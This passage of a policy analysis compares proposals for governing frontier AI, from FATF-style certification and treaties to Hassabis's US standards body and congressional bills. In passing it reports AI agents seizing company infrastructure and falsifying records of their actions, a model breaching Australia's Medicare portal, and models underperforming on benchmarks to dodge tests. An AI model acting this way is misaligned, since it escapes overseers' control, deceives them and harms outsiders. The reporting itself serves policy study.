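Shipping has a similar arrangement. The International Maritime Organization audits states, and ports can detain or turn away ships from those that fall short. This helps address the problem of owners registering ships in countries with lax rules, since those owners still want to do business elsewhere. AI developers could also move to such countries, and they too would want business abroad. However, AI is much harder to inspect at a border, because a customs officer cannot tell which model wrote a piece of software the way a port official can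 board a ship and count the lifeboats.

The closest precedent for the sanctions is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. It began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a G7 declaration, according to Trager's December 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs*, and has grown from 16 members to 40. About 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. The FATF assesses each country's laws and regulators. It puts countries with weak controls on a grey list and the worst on a black list, and requires members to scrutinize dealings with blacklisted countries more closely. A bank that mishandles a risky customer can face fines in the billions, so many banks stop doing business in those countries.

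A 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper by Kida and Paetzold estimated how grey-listing affected capital flows into 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. They used machine learning to select which of each economy's many characteristics to control for. When a country was on the grey list, its capital inflows were lower by an average of 7.6% of GDP, or $3.8 billion for an economy of $50 billion. The estimate could still include some effects of problems that alarmed both investors and the FATF, but even half of it would be large enough to concern a finance minister.

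The lists' effect on crime is harder to determine. The share of countries complying with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but Trager and colleagues acknowledge that trends in money laundering are hard to measure. A government can also pass a law to get off a list and then neglect to enforce it. An AI organisation would have the same difficulty, which is why Veldania's auditors looked at case files.

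The lists also hurt honest businesses, which lose access to banking when banks leave a listed country. AI companies might similarly leave a poor country whose regulator had failed an audit, if serving it brought legal risk and little revenue, and a clinic there would then lose its diagnostic tool. The IAIO could reduce this harm by restricting a country's AI exports first, and by exempting its hospitals and schools from any limits on imports of finished services.

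### Where the comparison breaks down

Nobody can recall copies of a model's weights the way an authority can ground a faulty aircraft. If Veldania's developer had published the model's weights a week before the failed audit, the trade restrictions would have kept the model out of products sold by law-abiding companies, but criminals everywhere could still have used it. Trade restrictions therefore work mainly as a threat that makes a government review models before release. Auditors would have to judge how a regulator is likely to handle the next model, which is harder than checking how it handled the last one.

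AI standards also go out of date much faster. If the capacity of AI agents keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will grow 11- to 64-fold between two audits two years apart. A regulator could pass an audit with a hacking test that is easy for every new model a year later. The IAIO would need to certify how quickly a regulator adopts new tests as well as which tests it uses. It could follow the FATF, which adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

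Aviation regulators also know a good deal about what makes an aircraft safe, because investigators have studied decades of crashes. AI evaluators lack comparable knowledge, so the IAIO could confirm that a regulator had tested a model properly and still be wrong about how dangerous the model is. This is a reason to start with modest standards, such as protecting model weights and reporting incidents, where auditors can collect solid evidence of compliance.

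Finally, the two countries with most of the world's AI are rivals, and an audit could reveal how a competitor trains its models. The great powers shared an interest in aviation safety because none of them gained much from another's crashes.

Trager's 2026 version of the plan addresses some of these difficulties. Cloud companies would look for violations in their systems and report them, much as banks report suspicious payments. This would give regulators evidence that does not come from the developer. That matters because, by Trager's account, about 1,200 OpenAI agents took over part of the company's infrastructure in the spring of 2026 and found a way to falsify the records of their actions. If every member country had the same rule, cloud companies also would not lose customers to less watchful competitors.

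The newer plan also sets more specific standards. These could ban models that pose serious biological risks, require outside evaluations, and allow AI systems to develop their successors only under strict supervision and with a way to stop them. Auditors could verify part of this remotely because a country's laws are public, but they could not tell from the laws alone whether anyone obeys them.

### Treaties that would inspect developers

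Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, go further and propose a treaty covering any model trained with more than an agreed amount of compute. Auditors would examine the model and how its developer protects against theft and manages risk. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause in development if the risks were unacceptable, a power the existing network of institutes lacks.

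The treaty is "conditional" because development could continue as long as the audits were satisfactory. The choice of threshold then determines how many developers it covers, and the earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review differ enormously:

| Proposal | Training operations | What would happen above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | Regulation |
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²⁴ | Only a multinational consortium could build the model |
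| Bilge | 10²³ | Only a joint international laboratory could build the model |
| Bilge | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Prohibition |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | Licence |
| PauseAI, a campaign group | 10²⁵ | Regulation |

Bilge's treaty would have prohibited Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train and which anyone can already download. A treaty with thresholds this low would have to deal with many existing models or exempt them. Thresholds also need frequent revision. Miotti and Wasil want governments to meet at least once a year to review theirs, while Heim and Koessler, who research compute, think revisions may be needed every couple of months.

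Institutes with the power to halt work need a standard for what evidence justifies using it. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, notes that a model may answer questions about biology without being able to help a beginner make a weapon. He recommends tests that would persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial in which some non-experts attempt relevant tasks with the model and others without it. Miotti and Wasil would instead make the developer show that its model is safe. Their rule protects the public better if tests miss dangers, but since nobody can yet prove that a frontier model is safe, a strict version would stop development altogether. A workable treaty could require specific evidence, such as outside experts trying and failing to steal the model's weights, and let the institutes order a pause if the developer could not provide it.

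Haydn Belfield's 2025 paper on four institutions for frontier AI borrows more directly from nuclear governance. National regulators would assess and approve large training runs in advance and collect reports on how data centres are used. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would monitor the regulators. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without certified regulation could not import advanced chips. The fourth institution would be a joint project by the United States and its allies to train frontier models.

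The blog Continuations proposes data centre inspections similar to the IAEA's nuclear inspections, in which inspectors routinely visit declared sites and can demand access at short notice. But under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, those inspections verify what states without nuclear weapons declare, and the states with the most advanced weapons have no such obligation. This makes the model awkward for AI, because the developers that most need checking are in the most advanced states. The IAEA also refers violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

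War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* examines a narrower agreement, under which the United States and China could build whatever they like as long as they declare every training run above a set size. Developers and data centres would keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would compare these with chip inventories and could request a controlled visit if it found a discrepancy.

| Plan | What is inspected | By whom | Access | Sanction |
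|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Each state's laws and regulator | The IAIO | Laws and regulators' records, and firms where a state asks for it | Members refuse imports and may withhold chips |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Models above a threshold, and their developers' security and management | Network of AI safety institutes | Audits of all three | Order to pause development |
| Belfield | National regulation and large training runs | National regulators, monitored by an international agency | Approvals in advance and data-centre reports | No imports of advanced chips |
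| War on the Rocks | Large training runs | Joint US-Chinese secretariat | Protected records, with visits if there is suspicion | Consequences agreed in advance |

Countries could combine these plans by starting with certification and making a safety institute's audit one of the standards. Emery-Xu and colleagues concluded in 2024 that it was too soon to tell whether the most feasible regime would rely on verification, stopping the spread of the technology, or a single international developer, and as of 2026 nobody has tried any of the three.

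### Checking a developer without learning its secrets

An inspector who can tell whether a company has broken a compute limit may also learn how it trains its models. War on the Rocks compares this with negotiations over a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Scientists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so banning underground tests required on-site inspections, but every inspection was also an opportunity to spy. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

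Data centres are easier to monitor than biological laboratories, where the same tank can make beer, vaccines or a weapon. Data centres are large, use a lot of electricity and depend on a few suppliers of chips. But one data centre may serve commercial customers, scientists and an intelligence agency at the same time. To check a training run, a monitor might want to know how many chips the site has, how they are connected and what they are being used for. The same information could also reveal how fast a country could expand a military project.

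Certification protects the leading companies' secrets by keeping international staff away from the companies. A national regulator has access to the secrets, and the IAIO reviews the regulator's work. But this makes the IAIO's auditors rely on a government that may want to protect its own developers. The IAIO could supplement the regulator's information with tips from other governments, as the IAEA did after inspectors learned of secret nuclear sites in Iraq in the early 1990s. The IAEA let only a few staff see the intelligence it received, punished leaks and kept its own ability to check the claims.

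Engineers are also working on chips that could prove how they had been used without revealing the training method. An article in War on the Rocks warns that even limited reports can reveal a lot when an analyst combines them with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements. Better AI makes such inferences easier, so it may improve verification but also make states less willing to allow it. The article therefore calls for systems that let the inspected party check exactly what was collected and kept, though it says these are unproven against a determined state. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, calls on governments to speed up work on verification so that parties who distrust each other can make agreements.

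Another option is to inspect chip factories. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause of about ten years in training frontier models. Manufacturers would switch from chips that can train these models to "inference-only" chips, which run existing models but are of little practical use for training. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, two of the researchers, explain the idea in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. An inspector could check whether a factory was complying without seeing any developer's code, but someone would still have to monitor the huge number of existing chips that can train models. The plan would also stop useful progress along with dangerous progress, so justifying it would take much stronger evidence of danger than justifying a licence.

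### If Washington and Beijing stay out

An organisation without the United States and China would have no direct authority over most of the world's computing power for AI. *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, a Bulgarian news summary of Trager's article, reports that he thinks it would still be worthwhile because American and Chinese companies would follow its rules to keep their customers and suppliers in Europe, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Gulf. The two powers also need the most advanced chip-printing machines from the Netherlands, precision optics from Germany and memory chips from South Korea.

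This threat is credible against Veldania but much less so against the United States. European companies that refused uncertified American models would have few good substitutes, and the Dutch would risk retaliation from their most important ally. The June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 showed that Washington can cut off customers abroad faster than they could organise a boycott. Members would do better to start with narrow demands that American companies already say they accept, such as reporting incidents, because a company would have little reason to give up the European market over those.

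The two powers may also have reasons of their own to join. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, the first half of a proposal for governing frontier AI, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each. Whether it is depends on what each side expects to gain by racing. In this invented example, higher numbers are better for the country making the choice:

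| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Each country does best if both hold back, because a race raises the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt the winner too. But a country that holds back alone does worst. If *p* is the probability that the rival will keep the agreement, restraint yields 3*p* on average and racing yields 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Restraint is therefore better when *p* is greater than one half.

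Verification makes each side more confident. It also gives early warning, so that a country whose rival cheats has time to catch up. If early warning raised the value of the worst outcome from 0 to 0.5, restraint would be the better choice once *p* exceeded one third. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) similarly argues that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

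The result changes if a country believes the winner of the race will dominate the world permanently. If racing against a restrained rival were worth 4 instead of 2, racing would be better whatever the rival did, so confidence in the rival's restraint would not help. War on the Rocks makes the same point about a leader that expects its advantage to last. Much therefore depends on what officials in Washington and Beijing believe the winner would gain. In November Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to introduce joint safeguards, but neither government has accepted outside checks.

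### The time it takes to build an institution

UN bodies have a reputation for reacting late because they must wait for their members to agree. In Goldberg's interview *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation partly defends them, noting that UN discussions of AI began in 2013 with autonomous weapons. But thirteen years later, governments still have no binding treaty on those weapons, and the negotiations recently had another setback.

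Other institutions started faster. Governments negotiated the Chicago Convention in little more than a month, though ICAO did not formally exist until April 1947, over two years after they signed it. The FATF needed no treaty. Trager and colleagues wanted governments to settle the structure of the IAIO within six months of a summit and write the detailed standards separately. Like the FATF, the 2026 plan would start without a treaty, through a declaration by a group of governments that others could join later.

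A declaration cannot compel anyone, but it may be enough for certification because each member's import law would be binding within its own territory. The power to halt development that Scholefield and colleagues propose would be harder to create this way. A British institute cannot lawfully order a company in California to stop a training run unless American law allows it. That power would need a treaty and new national laws, and the US Senate approves treaties only by a two-thirds vote.

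### Who would control the organisation

If the leading states write the standards, they may write them to suit their own companies. A $20 million licence would be a minor expense for OpenAI but could keep a university in Brazil out of the field. But if the leading states have little influence, they may not join. The IAEA reserves seats on its board for the ten states that the previous board considers most advanced in nuclear technology. Trager and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, with reserved seats that change hands as countries' abilities change. They would also give seats to technical experts, campaign groups and countries without frontier developers.

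In the 2026 version, the United States and China would have permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus. They would still be subject to the rules, but each could block a finding against itself. The group could prevent this by excluding each country from decisions on its own certificate and by publishing every audit. Investors and foreign buyers could then read the auditors' findings, even if the great powers never lost their certificates.

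Countries that only receive models have another reason to be suspicious, because they would have to meet the standards to keep their access to chips and models even though their own developers cause almost none of the danger. The IAIO would be easier to defend if these countries could qualify cheaply and got something in return. Trager and colleagues want the IAIO or a sister organisation to spread safe AI technology and its benefits. Adding tests in local languages to the standards would also help, since developers would have to meet those standards to sell anywhere in the group.

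### Does agreement have to wait for a crisis?

Researchers at Chatham House, a London think tank, have argued that only a crisis will make an international agreement possible. There is some historical precedent for this, since governments created the IAEA after Hiroshima and Nagasaki and designed the postwar rules for aviation during the Second World War. The incidents of 2026 have so far led only to declarations with no legal force, which suggests that an attack on a software company or a breach of a statistics portal is not alarming enough to produce a binding agreement.

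But a crisis creates only the will to act. After the Cuban missile crisis, the American and Soviet governments had a vivid sense of the danger, but their test ban talks in 1963 still failed to ban underground tests because they could not agree on how to check for them. The FATF reacted to the attacks of September 2001 within weeks, but it already had members, staff and a method for assessing countries. Without such an institution, governments might react as the US government did to Fable 5, with a hurried order that other countries had no part in. A crisis could also make agreement harder if each side blamed the other for it, or if the dangerous model was already on thousands of private computers.

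Even if Chatham House is right about when governments will sign, the preparation has to come before then. A few willing countries, such as Singapore, Canada and Britain, could let foreign auditors assess their AI regulators now, with no sanctions attached. The auditors would learn which questions reveal a weak regulator, how long an audit takes and how quickly its conclusions go out of date. Meanwhile, engineers could test chip monitoring at a data centre whose owner has volunteered, and invite an outside team to check how many of the centre's secrets the monitoring reports reveal.

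## Proposals for a US standards body that tests every frontier model

A single large country can set a test for foreign developers without waiting for other governments to agree on an institution. On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, urged the United States to do this in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wants a standards body to test every frontier model before release, whichever country it comes from. By early December there was no sign that anyone had set up such a body.

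Hassabis would model the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American brokerage firms. Those firms pay for FINRA, and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. AI companies would likewise provide most of the new body's money, which would have to cover expert staff and substantial computing power. Most board members would be independent, and the rest would come from industry, government and open-source development, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

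The body would choose benchmarks and treat any model that scored above a threshold as a frontier model. At first, developers would volunteer these models for testing up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover hacking, biological threats, and agents that deceive people or try to get around safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US. If the danger grew, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Companies that arranged this among themselves might break competition law, so they would need the government's backing.

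A threshold based on ability would cover a small but capable model that falls below the EU's compute threshold. However, a developer could avoid the tests by making its model underperform on the benchmarks. Hassabis expects developers to want the frontier label, which he calls a "prestige kind of asset", but it will be less attractive once it comes with a compulsory wait. He also wants to update the tests about every three months, which is ambitious given that AISI took five months to build Zero Energy.

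### From Évian to the White House

On 17 June, five days after Washington's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman joined President Trump and other leaders for a working lunch at the G7 summit in Évian, France. TechCentral reports that Hassabis's plan builds on a pitch that the heads of AI companies made to the leaders there. After the June discussions, China called for a global organisation open to all countries instead of one led by the United States, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*.

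In early July Altman proposed a US-led international forum in a Financial Times article. Hassabis published his own plan after months of briefing the Trump administration, rival companies and European officials, and the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed it within a day. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Bloomberg reported on 17 July that the White House was reviewing a proposal modeled on FINRA and developed with help from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

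The administration then took a different approach. On 4 August officials showed several large companies a draft of the voluntary testing framework that followed from Executive Order 14409. Forlini (2026), in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that only participating companies would learn the details. Smaller developers were unhappy about this, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. Other countries would also struggle to adopt an American standard without access to its contents.

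On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Hassabis had hoped his standards body would be running by the end of the year. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December officials and the accord's signatories agreed instead that each company would hire its own external auditor by 31 December.

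### How far a US market rule would reach

A US test could protect people in other countries, as the EU's rules can. A developer that fixes a dangerous fault to pass the test will usually sell the corrected model everywhere, because maintaining a separate, faulty version would cost more and have no benefit.

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier AI law that applies to any developer whose models are available in the state. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* calls the result a de facto national framework. OpenAI has published a governance plan designed to satisfy all three, although most of its customers live outside those states.

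A developer will comply only if it expects to earn more from American customers than compliance costs. Suppose, for illustration, that testing and fixing a model costs $30 million. A developer that expects to earn $500 million from the model in the United States will pay, but one that expects to earn $10 million there will leave the US market and keep selling the untested model elsewhere.

Hassabis's condition also applies only to deployment in the United States, so a model that failed could still be sold elsewhere. A developer in California could offer it in Brazil while blocking American users, much as X limited some of Grok's functions by location. Unless Washington used export controls to prevent this, other countries might receive models that had been rejected as unsafe in the United States.

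Open-weight models are even harder to oversee, because Americans could download the weights of Z.ai's next model from a foreign website before the standards body had tested it. Hassabis's plan would do the least about such models, though he told Axios that open models beyond any government's control could have serious biological and nuclear capabilities within 18 months.

The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill introduced in October, proposes narrower limits. It would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

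Some governments would also distrust the body. A Chinese developer would have to hand an unreleased model to an organisation that answers to the US government. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that even allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would be reluctant to let an American body funded by industry set international standards. Even if a model passed the tests, these allies would not be guaranteed access to it, because the Commerce Department could still use the export controls it used in June. The body might have made that episode less chaotic, since Fable 5 would have gone through agreed tests before release and Anthropic would have had a set procedure for fixing the flaw that Amazon reported.

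### Industry expertise and the risk of capture

The best case for the body is that the government's approach has been slow and unpredictable. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staffer, argued in June that nobody, including the officials deciding, knew what a company had to show to release a powerful model. Without a standard, those officials would refuse every request. The same essay mentions reports that CAISI's staff were under a stop-work order for much of the crisis. A body with industry money could pay salaries that compete with the companies', and developers could prepare for its tests in advance.

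Outside experts can't replace the government entirely. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the House, argues that private testers lack the security clearances needed for some of the work. Hassabis proposes that federal agencies and national laboratories help with national security tests, which partly answers this objection.

The main danger is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The Council on Foreign Relations compares company-funded testing to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the firms selling bonds paid the agencies that rated those bonds. FINRA tries to prevent capture by having more public members than industry members on its board, but critics worry that the public members acquire conflicts of interest over time.

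FINRA's record partly supports both sides. It employs specialists and can punish firms without going to court. But in 2009 a committee of its board found that it had failed to act on repeated warnings about Allen Stanford, who ran a multibillion-dollar investment fraud through a firm that FINRA supervised. Its examiners had also missed signs of Bernard Madoff's fraud. The SEC missed that fraud too, so public funding does not guarantee competent supervision.

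FINRA also has powers that Hassabis's body would initially lack. A firm generally has to belong to FINRA to trade for the public, so expulsion can put it out of business. But in 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision. A private body that kept models off the American market might face a similar challenge. It would be legally safer for the body to test models and a federal official to decide whether to block them.

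The Council on Foreign Relations also suggests that companies pay for shared testing equipment, but that none of their money go to the people who define what counts as safe. This would reduce the risk of capture without giving up the companies' expertise, provided that Congress or a foundation paid for the standards every year.

Smaller rivals have a separate complaint, that testing would burden them more than large companies. Hassabis exempts models below the frontier, but a start-up that builds a frontier model would face the same tests as Google. If those tests and any fixes cost $10 million, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.05% of its revenue on them, while a company with revenue of $50 million would spend 20%. A month's delay would also hurt a start-up more if it had nothing else to sell.

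The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, instead places more duties on larger developers. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish reports and disclose incidents. Only companies with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a yearly audit. Basing duties on company size is sensible for paperwork and audits, but a start-up's model can be just as dangerous as Google's. Every frontier model should undergo the same safety tests, and public money could cover the cost for small developers.

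### What the other companies and the White House propose

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in June for a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify a new type of aircraft before airlines can fly it. From the start, the agency would have the legal power to block unsafe models.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, was weaker. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even if officials learned that a model could break into well-protected networks, as GPT-6.2 Astra can, they might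 still struggle to prove that a disaster was imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

On 30 November Amodei published a tougher outline. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that the outline includes independent evaluators working inside companies and a government power to block models deemed unsafe. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successor.

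Altman's forum would be led by the United States but international from the start. For domestic rules, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline.

Companies commit to the least under the White House accord. Each should monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an external auditor, and appoint a board committee to read their reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord carries no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). AI Central's *Incumbent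 Advantage* argues that the signatories already do most of this and could later get their own practices written into law, leaving smaller rivals to bear the cost of catching up.

| Proposal | Who decides on release | Who pays | Power to block | What other countries may see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | The developer at first, later the body | Mostly AI companies | In the US market, once testing is mandatory | Nothing promised, though Hassabis hopes for shared standards |
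| Amodei's agency | A federal agency | Anthropic's draft bill lets developers pay evaluators | Yes, but only for imminent disasters in the draft bill | Under the draft bill, evaluators report imminent dangers to the Commerce Department |
| OpenAI's domestic plan | The developer, after CAISI's evaluation | Taxpayers for CAISI, developers for yearly audits | None | The findings and the developer's response, which it must publish |
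| White House accord | The developer | Each company pays its own auditor | None | Auditors report to the company's board |

One advantage of the accord over Hassabis's plan is that it covers training as well as release, so it could apply to unreleased models like the one that got into Australia's Medicare portal.

### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed stronger rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the first three bills in this table. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in force.

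| Bill | Who tests | Power over release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
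| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency | Developers must generally follow the agency's recommendations before release |

The SAFE AI Act would best address the incidents of 2026, because evaluators would test models before companies used them internally. Developers would also be liable if their models took unintended actions against outsiders. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law, or in September 2028 if it became law in March 2027.

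Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. Like OpenAI's plan, it would let a developer proceed if the government missed the deadline. This would prevent officials from delaying a model indefinitely, but an understaffed agency could let untested models through when several arrive at once. A better rule would allow one further extension when early results were alarming.

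A bill from Ted Lieu, another House Democrat, would let the Department of Homeland Security order that an AI system be slowed or shut down after a serious incident. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face prompted the bill, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that its definition of an incident excludes structured testing. The bill might therefore not cover another attack of the same kind.

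None of these bills had become law by early December, and any that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They can pass bills in the House without Republican votes, but would need many of them to reach the two-thirds of each chamber required to override a veto from Trump.

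### What a receiving state could ask for

TechCentral notes that Hassabis's plan gives African governments no say in a body that could decide which models reach their markets. The American bills would likewise leave the decision to officials in Washington. A receiving state could still benefit from the testing if it could see the results. South Africa, for example, could require any frontier model it buys for its hospitals to have passed the American test. Many countries already approve medicines this way, relying on the decisions of larger agencies.

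As with AISI's results, South Africa would need the details behind a pass. It would also need to know which models failed, since a developer could still offer it a model that Americans were not allowed to use. OpenAI's plan comes closest to meeting this need because developers would publish what CAISI found. The framework that the White House showed companies in August would give a foreign ministry almost no useful information.

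A seat on the board would be harder to obtain, because the tests would reveal new ways to attack computers and perhaps to make weapons, and the US government would want to limit who saw the results. Receiving states could more easily get early access to models to test safeguards in local languages, since those tests would involve fewer secrets. If the US body required developers to fix the faults found in these tests, countries with small markets would gain some of the influence that countries with large markets have.
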